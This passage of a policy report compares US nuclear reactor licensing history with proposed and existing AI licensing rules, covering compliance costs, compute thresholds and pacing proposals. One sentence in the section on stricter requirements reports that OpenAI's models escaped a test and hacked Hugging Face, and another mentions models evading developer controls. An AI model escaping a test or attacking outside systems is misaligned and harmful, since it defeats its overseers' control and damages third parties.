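The two results are compatible if companies respond to slow reviews partly by moving to other diseases. A comparison between diseases would then show a large effect even if total research hardly changed. Similarly, an AI regulator that took a year to review models with advanced biological skills but a month to review coding assistants might push developers towards coding without reducing their research spending. Since AI that writes code also helps to build the next model, this shift could speed up frontier development.

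## The history of US reactor licensing

American companies kept developing drugs after 1962, though more slowly, while reactor building came much closer to stopping. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, and established firms stalled along with everyone else. Licensing is an obvious possible cause, since every new reactor needed a federal licence. But electricity demand, interest rates and the productivity of construction workers also changed in the 1970s, and researchers still disagree about how much of the decline licensing caused.

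### Who needs which permission

A vendor, such as Westinghouse or General Electric, designs a reactor and sells it to a utility, which has the plant built and sells the electricity. The utility needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975.

Under the original procedure, a utility applied twice, first for a construction permit and then for an operating licence. According to the NRC, the first application contained a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental report, and financial and antitrust information. The construction permit allowed the utility to build the plant but not to run it. The two steps are roughly like a training licence and a release licence for AI.

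A utility could therefore spend billions on a plant and then fail to get permission to operate it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says the NRC created a combined licensing process because of this risk. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* says that since 1989 a utility has been able to apply for a single licence to build and operate a plant. The utility must specify in advance the inspections and tests the finished plant will have to pass, and the NRC checks the results before the reactor starts.

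A vendor can also seek a design certification, which approves a design without tying it to a particular plant. According to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*, a certification lasts 15 years, and any utility can refer to it when applying for a combined licence. The utility must still get approval for its site. The vendor's one long review therefore makes later reviews easier for its customers.

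### How the orders stopped

Four vendors (Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering, and Babcock & Wilcox) supplied nearly all the reactors American utilities ordered in the 1960s and 1970s. Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (1998) reports that utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one ordered after 1973. According to an NRC count from before the recent revival, regulators had issued 126 operating licences in five decades, and about 100 other plants had started licensing but never finished. Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* (2023) puts the cancelled plans at 172 gigawatts, more than the 130 gigawatts of all operating, retired and prospective American plants combined.

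The plants that were completed took longer and longer to build. Westinghouse supplied both reactors at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. By the dates in the International Atomic Energy Agency's table *United States of America*, the first took six years and three months from the start of construction to commercial operation. The second, begun less than four years after the first was begun, took thirteen and a half years. Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee, an extreme case, got its operating licence in 1996, 26 years after it was ordered.

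Adjusted for inflation, the last reactor of this period cost almost seven times as much per megawatt as the first, according to *Future Nuclear construction costs* (Lévêque, 2014).

### Old plants survived, new designs stalled

The utilities and the vendors were both incumbents, but the collapse affected them differently.

A utility with a finished plant could keep selling electricity from it. The original operating licences lasted 40 years, and the NRC has since extended most of them to 60. Six reactors had a further extension to 80 years, and the owners of about 19 more wanted one, according to an early count in Energy Skeptic's *Nuclear power in the U.S. is dead, reactors shutting down*. Nuclear plants supplied roughly 20 per cent of American electricity in 2019, not much below their peak of 23 per cent in 1995 (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020, *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear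 power plant construction*). But competition from cheap natural gas and renewable power put several plants at risk, and four closed although their owners could have applied for extensions.

Reactor vendors needed new orders to keep building reactors. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, considered how companies might cope with no new orders for three to five years and few or none for another five or more. The agency put the industry's workforce at about 90,000. About half of them operated and maintained existing reactors, which meant that many jobs would continue even without new orders.

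The vendors kept designing reactors. Before it certified a design from NuScale, a newcomer, the NRC had certified six others, all traditional, large, water-cooled reactors (Fortune, 2023). American utilities have built only one of the six, Westinghouse's AP1000. South Korean companies developed another, the APR1400, from designs by the American company Combustion Engineering, and built it in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The first BWRX-300, a small reactor from General Electric's successor company, is under construction in Canada.

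So reactor licensing partly protected incumbent utilities' existing plants, but the technical leaders did not keep up their pace while newcomers waited.

### What the cost studies measured

Studies of reactor costs disagree partly because they include different costs. In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (2007), Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman estimated the cost of producing electricity at each of 99 American reactors, including construction, interest, fuel and running costs. They advised that anyone who forecasts costs far from the historical median should have to justify the difference.

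Most other researchers use the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if a company could build it in one night and pay no interest. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all reactors ever built, in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). They found that costs had risen sharply in the United States but much less in many other countries, and had fallen in some places and periods. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

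Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accused Lovering and colleagues of choosing their data selectively and ignoring problems with the French figures. They also criticised the use of overnight costs, which exclude interest. This is a strong objection, because a study that leaves out interest also leaves out much of the cost of delay. If licensing did harm mainly by making utilities wait, overnight costs will understate that harm.

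Suppose a utility spends $5 billion at an even pace and pays 10 per cent interest a year. Interest adds about $1.7 billion if construction takes six years and $4.3 billion if it takes twelve, so the six extra years cost $2.6 billion. At 5 per cent interest, they cost only about $1 billion. Slow regulation and high interest rates coincided around 1980, and there is no single correct way to divide the added cost between them.

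Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the overnight costs of 107 American nuclear plants rose by a factor of about 2.15 with each doubling of total capacity. Engineers usually expect costs to fall with experience, and one standard guideline assumes a 6 per cent drop per doubling. Costs also rose within individual designs. For three of the four standard designs that utilities had built in quantity, the first plant was the cheapest, and for the fourth it was among the cheapest.

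Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, compared France with the United States. Slow projects tend to be expensive, but expensive trouble on site also makes a project slow, so a simple correlation can't show which causes which. They therefore used changes in expected electricity demand. A utility that expects weaker demand has less reason to hurry, and this changes the construction time without any trouble on site. (The method could still mislead if weak demand raised costs in some other way, for example by leaving suppliers with too little work.)

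Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that building the same design repeatedly shortened construction and so reduced costs. They found a significant benefit from experience with earlier plants only where the same architect-engineer, the firm that plans and manages construction, had built the same model before. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that the study also found that new designs raised costs. An industry with many utilities, several vendors and many different builders would therefore have learned slowly under any licensing system.

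### How much of this did licensing cause?

The best evidence against the regulators is that they changed the requirements while plants were under construction. In 1971 a court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the Atomic Energy Commission had neglected its environmental duties. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* says the revised rules affected 88 reactors then in permitting, construction or licensing. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, and Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* says that delays increased dramatically and the cost of those plants "went through the roof". A construction permit gave a utility little protection from rule changes, because the plant still had to satisfy whatever rules applied when it was finished.

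Regulation's effect on costs is harder to quantify. For a standard Westinghouse plant, Eash-Gates and colleagues traced 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervisors' salaries, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. According to a government cost database from the time, much of this came from new safety rules and companies' reactions to them, but rework, constantly changing designs and low morale also contributed. The 72 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the cost of regulation.

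Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed roughly 30 per cent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff disrupting work on site. This probably understates the effect of safety rules, which also influenced designs and working practices. The figure also may not hold for the rest of the plant, because the containment's direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of the plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987.

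Construction was also going badly. The amount of material workers installed per hour fell by about 14 per cent across American construction, and five to six times as fast in nuclear construction, with a sharp drop just after Three Mile Island. Skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours. In a survey at six plants, 27 per cent of that lost time came from missing materials and tools, which is hard to blame on regulators.

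Weak demand seems a better explanation for the end of new orders. The rapid growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities began cancelling plants they had ordered for customers who never appeared, years before Three Mile Island. *Office of Technology Assessment on Nuclear Power*, a 2008 post on the blog Sovietologist, quotes the agency's 1984 list of the financial risks facing utilities, which puts uncertain demand first, followed by high capital costs, operating problems, increasing regulation and public opposition. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes the absence of new construction starts between 1977 and 2013 mainly to cheaper gas and past construction delays.

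Many utilities cancelled reactors they already had permission to build. The NRC's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* lists construction permits for Hope Creek 2, which its owner cancelled in 1981, and for both reactors at Marble Hill, cancelled in 1985. Regulation may still have contributed to these cancellations, since the owners had no operating licence and could still expect new requirements. The later combined licences removed most of that risk, so they are a better test of whether licensing was what held back construction. The NRC completed its reviews of combined licence applications for 14 new reactors. Utilities started building four of them and finished two.

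The four reactors they started were at Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina. The owners of the Summer project abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. By 2020 the estimated cost of the Vogtle expansion had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion, and workers there were placing concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. An industry representative in Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan* said that the biggest difficulties at the first such projects had little or nothing to do with the combined licensing process. This statement is more credible because the industry has reason to blame the regulator.

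France, Japan and South Korea also licensed their reactors, but their costs rose less than in the US. French costs fell when the same firm built several plants of one model. The Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* attributes low costs in South Korea and China to building mature designs many times. Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that outsiders have verified few of the cost figures from South Korea, China or Japan, though those countries' short construction times are better established. In France, the Flamanville reactor, a new design built after a long gap in construction, ran far over time and budget.

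Licensing probably contributed a lot to the delays and added costs of American plants in the 1970s, mostly because the rules kept changing. It explains the collapse in orders less well, since weak demand might have caused that by itself. Other countries have shown that requiring approval need not stop an industry when the rules are stable and designs are repeated.

### What NuScale had to pay

NuScale, founded in 2007, was the first company to get a small modular reactor design certified. Its reactor uses ordinary water for cooling, as large reactors do, but relies on gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps.

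NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing the information for its application. The application ran to over 12,000 pages, with more than 2 million pages of supporting material. According to Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts*, the review took NRC staff over 250,000 hours and cost NuScale about $70 million in fees. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives an average of about 179,000 hours for six certification reviews, or $57 million at $317 an hour.

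Most of the $500 million, then, was not fees. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) likewise attributes most of an earlier project's estimated $800 million cost to designing and testing the reactor. A careful company would do some of that work without a regulator, so the licence added less than the headline figure. But a newcomer has to find all of the money before it sells anything, which makes the burden *F*/*B* very large. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021) objects in particular to open-ended hourly fees. NuScale could not budget for them properly because the NRC set a 42-month schedule but gave it no estimate of the hours.

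NuScale got through licensing because it had rich backers. The engineering company Fluor was its majority investor, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* reports more than $400 million in federal funding for small reactors since 2014.

The review also shows how rules written for a familiar product can fit a new one badly. The NRC's usual procedure treated electricity supply as a separate chapter, since a conventional reactor needs reliable power to stay safe. NuScale's reactor didn't, but reviewers could confirm this only after finishing several other chapters. In the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022), the staff admitted that the approach did not suit such a design. They also blamed NuScale for applying before it had finished the design. Tests of a new emergency cooling valve led to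 repeated changes during the review. NuScale complained that it could not appeal the staff's interpretations, and that the burden therefore grew from one applicant to the next.

NRC staff finished their review on schedule in August 2020, and the certification took effect in early 2023, a little over six years after NuScale applied. By then the company wanted to sell a more powerful version, which needed another review. The NRC approved that design in May 2025, two months early. Approval did not lead to a plant. A group of Utah utilities had planned to build the first one with up to $1.355 billion in federal funding, as Atomic Insights' *Why did the Carbon Free Power Project get cancelled?* recounts. They called it off in November 2023 when too few local utilities had signed up for the power.

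### Faster reviews since 2024

Congress responded to complaints like these with the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The act cut the hourly fee for advanced reactor applicants from $318 to $148 starting in October 2025, according to the NRC. At the lower rate, a review of average length would cost about $27 million instead of $57 million. The discount depends on whether the reactor significantly improves on older ones, not on the size of the company, so an established vendor with a new design can also get it.

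In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to keep existing reactors running within 12 months.

The NRC has since issued three construction permits for advanced commercial reactors, all in 2026. It had issued one for a smaller test reactor in 2023:

| Applicant and design | Review began | Permit | Time taken |
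|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Power: salt-cooled test reactor | late 2021 | December 2023 | about 24 months |
| TerraPower: sodium-cooled reactor | May 2024 | March 2026 | 22 months |
| Tennessee Valley Authority: water-cooled reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months |
| Dow: gas-cooled reactors from X-energy | spring 2025 | November 2026 | about 18 months |

The date of Kairos's permit comes from SMR Intel. The 18 months often given for TerraPower's review cover only the staff's technical work. The NRC first planned to take 27 months, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. In July 2025, two months after the executive order, it moved its target to the end of the year, then missed that date by three months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. TerraPower's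 permit was the first in more than 40 years for a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water.

The only established vendor had the quickest review. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) notes that the vendor's reactor builds on a larger design that the NRC had already certified, which fits the familiarity explanation from the drug studies. But the Tennessee Valley Authority also had an approved site before it applied, and four reviews are far too few to separate these effects. X-energy's design was new to the regulator in several ways, including its bed of fuel pebbles and refuelling while the reactor runs, yet its review took only about four months longer.

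Entrants designed three of the four reactors, so the present system does not shut them out. But they are not typical start-ups. Bill Gates chairs TerraPower, and X-energy has federal support and a large industrial customer.

The speed of these reviews also depended on a government that wanted reactors built. The law requiring a permit was the same in 2016, when NuScale applied, as in 2026. An AI developer would likewise struggle to predict from a licensing bill how long its review would take under the next president.

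TerraPower began building in April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). The Tennessee Valley Authority has not announced a construction date. Dow has not decided whether to build and may make a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). All of these commercial plants will also need operating licences.

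### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator could easily become as attached to one kind of system as the NRC is to water-cooled reactors. If it built its tests around today's large language models, it would find a very different kind of system hard to judge. This would hurt entrants with unusual approaches most, but it would also hurt a leader that wanted to change its methods. If all developers kept to the approved kind of model to avoid delay, frontier progress would slow wherever it depended on a new kind of system.

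Rules that change halfway through a project could also harm AI developers. If officials added a requirement during a training run, the developer might have to repeat months of work. The leader would probably lose the most money because its runs are the largest, but an entrant might be unable to pay for a second attempt. A combined licence would reduce this risk by fixing the tests before training starts, though officials would have to guess what the model will be able to do.

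Other parts of the history are a poor guide to AI licensing. A reactor ties up billions of dollars for six to thirteen years before it earns anything. A training run takes months, so a licensing review would cost an AI developer much less in interest than in lost sales. Reactor vendors had only a few dozen possible customers, all of whom cut back when electricity demand slowed. AI developers sell to millions of people and businesses, and demand for their products is growing quickly.

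The biggest difference between reactors and AI models is how long they stay competitive. A kilowatt-hour from a 1970s reactor is as good as one from a new reactor, so a utility can keep earning money under an old licence for 80 years. An AI model faces better competitors within months. Exempting models already on sale from licensing would protect their revenue only briefly, and the leader would soon need approval for a successor. The leader would therefore have far more to lose from a stalled regulator than the owners of nuclear plants did.

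## Compliance costs and thresholds for AI developers

NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing one licence application. The frontier AI laws now in force require far less of developers, and published estimates of their cost are small. A licence with serious testing and security requirements would cost more, and entrants' share of that cost would depend on which models the law covered.

### What developers would pay for

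The most widely quoted figures come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act. The Commission expected a typical high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to cost about €170,000 to develop. Meeting the Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9 per cent of the development cost. A supporting study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These estimates leave out frontier models, because negotiators added the rules for the largest general-purpose models only in 2023.

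American state legislatures mainly estimate what a bill will cost the government. To estimate developers' costs, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several chatbots in 2025 how many hours it would take to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from about 1,000 to 2,800 hours in the first year, which is less than the work of two full-time employees. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but the range is plausible for a law that mostly makes developers write down and publish what they do. The estimates leave out the cost of the safety work itself.

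California's SB 53 is cheap to comply with for the same reason. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it omits many of the stricter requirements of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. These included safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Moses (2026) adds in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law requires a lab to undergo an audit or sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

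The tests that Amodei proposed in June would cost more. A developer would have to pay for outside testing, strong security for its model weights, regular attempts to break into its own systems, and staff to report incidents promptly. Security is probably the hardest of these to price, but Anthropic's recent work gives a rough idea of the scale. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved.

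We measure the burden of these costs by comparing them with a development budget. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The leading developers spend more now, so the last column below overstates the burden on a leader today. The $200 hourly rate and the cost per person are assumptions.

| Annual cost | Amount | Burden on an entrant with $100 million | Burden on a leader with $5 billion |
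|---|---|---|---|
| EU quality management system, first year | $0.4 million | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| RAISE Act paperwork, 2,800 hours at $200 | $0.6 million | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Ten outside evaluators at $500,000 each | $5 million | 5% | 0.1% |
| 100 safety and security staff at $1 million each | $100 million | 100% | 2% |

Paperwork alone is too cheap to slow any company that can afford to train a frontier model. Security on Anthropic's scale, however, would consume an entrant's whole budget. An entrant has fewer systems to protect and would not need 100 security staff, but a thief who wants model weights would attack a small company as skilfully as a large one, so part of the security cost is fixed.

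Differing state laws could add to the fixed cost of compliance. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. If states did so, each additional set of rules would burden small developers most. So far, however, the state laws overlap heavily. KPMG reports that Illinois based its law on California's and New York's, with some additions, and CSIS sees bills in other states, including Michigan, converging on published safety frameworks. A developer can probably reuse most of one state's paperwork in another.

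The requirements may soon get stricter. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September the governor told state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors inside the labs and kill switches.

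Lost time could cost a leading developer more than any of this. A developer that spends $5 billion a year on research computing spends about $580 million in six weeks, almost six times the cost of the 100 staff. A rule that stopped all development for six weeks would waste most of that sum. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model did not, because the company had other work for its chips and researchers.

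### Which developers the laws cover

Most frontier AI laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Computation is measured in arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers.

| Law | Computation | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" rules | More than 10²⁵ operations | No minimum |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
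| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue |

A smaller company that crosses California's computation threshold must publish basic information about its model and report serious incidents, but it does not have to publish a full safety framework. New York's legislature first passed a bill that covered companies spending more than $100 million on training computation. The state later agreed to use California's revenue test instead. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU's threshold on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it.

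The penalties also scale differently. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* puts California's fine at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 1047 would have based penalties on the cost of the computation used to train the model.

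How many companies each law covers is uncertain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the choice of covered companies as one of California's open design questions. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU threshold by June 2025. It projected that about ten models would exceed California's threshold by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Because most large developers release several models, the ten would probably come from fewer than ten companies. The clearest candidates are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

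In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning similarly forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ training operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Even at the low end of these wide ranges, a law written for a handful of models would soon cover dozens.

The thresholds are also cheaper to reach than they may sound. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million, not counting staff or failed experiments. A well-funded start-up can afford that. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs $140 million, which excludes many more companies even without a revenue test.

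### Fixed and moving thresholds

A developer that keeps training larger models eventually crosses any fixed threshold. If its training computation grows by a factor *g* a year and it starts a factor *k* below the threshold, it crosses after *t* years, where *gᵗ* = *k*. This gives

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used for frontier models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, an entrant whose largest model used 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, would cross that threshold in about 1.7 years (ln 10 / ln 4) and reach California's 1.7 years later. Its budget would probably have grown by then, but its revenue might not have, so California's revenue test protects it for longer than the European law does.

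The leader passed the EU and California thresholds long ago. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023, used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Fourfold annual growth from there gives about 5 × 10²⁶ by mid-2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. At that rate, the largest model now would have used almost 4 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 350 times the EU threshold and 35 times California's. Raising a threshold to a level still below the frontier would therefore exempt followers and entrants but not the leader.

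Better algorithms let developers build capable models without crossing the computation threshold. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a capability that first took 35 times California's threshold could be matched below the threshold in a little over three years (ln 35 / ln 3). In late 2024, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. The reasoning model it built on V3 shook stock markets in January 2025. A fixed threshold can therefore cover an inefficient entrant with a mediocre model while missing an efficient follower with a much better one.

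A threshold could instead move with the frontier, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest one so far. An entrant below the threshold would never cross it if its training computation grew at the same rate as the frontier. If the entrant started at a tenth of the threshold and grew eightfold a year while the frontier grew fourfold, it would take 3.3 years to cross, compared with 1.1 years for a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would cover a nearly steady 14 to 16 or so new models a year through 2028.

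A rising threshold misses efficient models even sooner than a fixed one. The threshold rises fourfold in a year, while the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third. A year later, a developer could therefore match a model that was exactly at the old threshold using a twelfth of the computation set by the new one. This matters a lot if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, but little if the aim is to slow the leader.

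To delay the frontier by a year, a licence would also have to cover every follower less than a year behind, since an uncovered follower could reach the new frontier before the delayed leader. A year ago the leader used a quarter of the computation it uses now, and today's algorithms could match that older model with a third as much, or a twelfth of what the leader uses now. The threshold could therefore be no higher than a twelfth of the largest training run. A threshold of a tenth would nearly be enough, since it would cover followers up to about 11 months behind.

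A threshold that moves with the frontier would be difficult to apply in practice. Companies rarely publish how much computation they used, so the regulator would need confidential reports to know where the threshold was. A developer might also start training a model that seemed to be covered and find at the end that a rival's much larger run had exempted it. A fixed threshold with a scheduled yearly review would be easier to plan around and could follow the frontier almost as well.

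### Rules meant to slow the leaders

A compute threshold determines which companies a rule covers, but the requirement itself determines whom the rule slows. Anthropic and Amodei proposed several such rules in 2026. The forecasters behind Gan's race scenario published others in August, in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The rules depend on different features of a company or its models:

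| Proposal | Scales with | Slows most |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: tests above a compute threshold | Neither, once a model is covered | Entrants just above the threshold |
| Amodei, September: limit on research computation | Size | The largest developer, if the limit is a fixed amount |
| Amodei, November: safeguards required at each capability level | Capability | The leader, or a follower with weak safeguards |
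| Amodei, November: wait before using a new model for research | Capability | Developers that rely most on their newest model |
| AI Futures Project: minimum shares for customers and safety | Size | Developers with few customers |
| AI Futures Project: only older models for AI research | Capability | The leader |
| AI Futures Project: limit on monthly risk | Capability and safeguards | The most dangerous developer |

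#### Anthropic's tests

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically test developers and their frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

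Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that these conditions might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

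The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the threshold instead. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft bill classed models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, and Sacks predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Growth in training compute partly supports his prediction, since a start-up at a tenth of the threshold could cross it in less than two years. But "most of Silicon Valley" seems exaggerated, because most AI start-ups build on other companies' models and never train a large one.

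Hashim's and Sacks's objections are compatible, because the draft would have made many companies pay for tests but would rarely have let the government stop the leader. Of the proposals here, the draft comes closest to what critics of licensing fear, a rule that burdens entrants without restricting the frontier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said after the criticism that it would revise the bill.

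#### Amodei's limits on pace

In September, Amodei asked for three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research before models reached critical capability levels.

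Officials could limit the pace of AI development by restricting the computation that each company uses to make models more capable. Allowing every company the same number of chips for research would cut the most from the company with the most chips and let smaller rivals catch up, while a limit set as an equal share of each company's chips would leave the largest company with the largest research programme.

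By November, Amodei preferred a rule requiring safeguards at each capability level, which would apply to the leading developer first. Parekh points out that the October draft let officials act only if there was an imminent danger, whereas the November plan would not require one. In September, Karpf described Anthropic as the company winning the race, so the rule might well have stopped Anthropic first.

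According to Parekh, the November plan would also make companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Such an assessment costs about the same for a large company as for a small one, but the plan exempts entrants that are far from the frontier.

How much the proposed waiting period would slow a company depends on how much its newest model contributes to research. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If the company had to work without any AI during the wait, it would still progress at about half its usual speed, so it would lose about seven days during a 14-day wait and 45 during a 90-day wait. With a six-month cycle, the 90-day wait would then reduce the number of generations per year by about a fifth,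 instead of the third calculated earlier for a complete stop. In practice the loss would be smaller, because older models could continue to help.

Even so, a few weeks' delay matters to competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On the same assumption, a 90-day wait that applied to only one of them could erase half of a three-month lead.

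#### The AI Futures Project's options

The AI Futures Project starts with a temporary pause, in which companies would have to use all their computation to serve outside customers. Researchers could still make existing models cheaper to run, but nobody could train a new one.

A longer-lasting option would reserve, for example, 70 per cent of each company's computation for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish their safety code and results. Rivals could then read any capability research that a company disguised as safety work. Even so, the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of computation spent on capability research.

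The minimum for customers matters because, in Gan's race model, labs met a 25 per cent minimum for safety by serving fewer customers, and they sped up. Labs that had to reserve 70 per cent for customers could not meet the safety minimum this way.

The AI Futures Project argues that rules on computation would apply to all frontier companies equally, so a government could not use them to punish a company it disliked. But the same percentages would affect companies differently. Suppose at least 70 per cent of a company's chips must serve customers and at most 5 per cent can be used for capability research. If its customers can keep *D* chips busy, the company can use at most *D*/14 for this research. A developer with enough customers for 70,000 chips could use 5,000. One with enough for 7,000 could use only 500, however many chips it owned, and an entrant without customers could use none. Developers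 short of customers would probably cut their prices, which would spread existing capabilities faster while frontier progress slowed.

Companies might also pay outsiders to generate training data with AI. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy such data. That would hurt followers more than the leader, since followers gain more by training on a stronger model's outputs.

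Another option would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. This would hurt the leader most, because its newest models are better for research than anyone else's. If a follower could buy access to the leader's nine-month-old model, both could use it for their research. Customers could also have a new model for months before its developer could use it to build the next one, which reverses the usual order. According to the AI Futures Project's modelling, capabilities would grow faster at first than under the minimum shares and more slowly later, when progress would be more dangerous.

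The option the AI Futures Project considers ideal would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe and keep it below, for example, 1 per cent a month. The leader would usually have to slow down first, but a company could continue if it chose a safer, less efficient kind of model, and even a follower would have to stop if it were careless.

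The AI Futures Project derives the limit of 1 per cent risk a month per company by assuming three companies and a total risk of about 40 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile with a long slowdown. Three companies at the limit would reach that total in about 17 months, but the dangerous period would last 18 months even at full speed. If the rule stretched that period to 30 months, the limit would have to be about 0.6 per cent a month to keep the total risk the same.

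Assessors would also have to estimate a danger that nobody has observed, while companies pressed them for a lower estimate. A government could exploit the same uncertainty to hold back a company it disliked, whether or not that company was leading. Auditors can measure the share of chips used to serve customers much more objectively, which is the main reason to prefer the cruder rules until reliable assessors exist.

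## Approval systems already applied to AI: the United States in 2026 and China since 2023

In June 2026 the US government kept the newest models of two leading developers from most of their customers, although no American law required a licence. China has required something close to a licence for releasing models since August 2023. Both records are short, but they concern AI itself and show which developers officials delayed.

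### The June order

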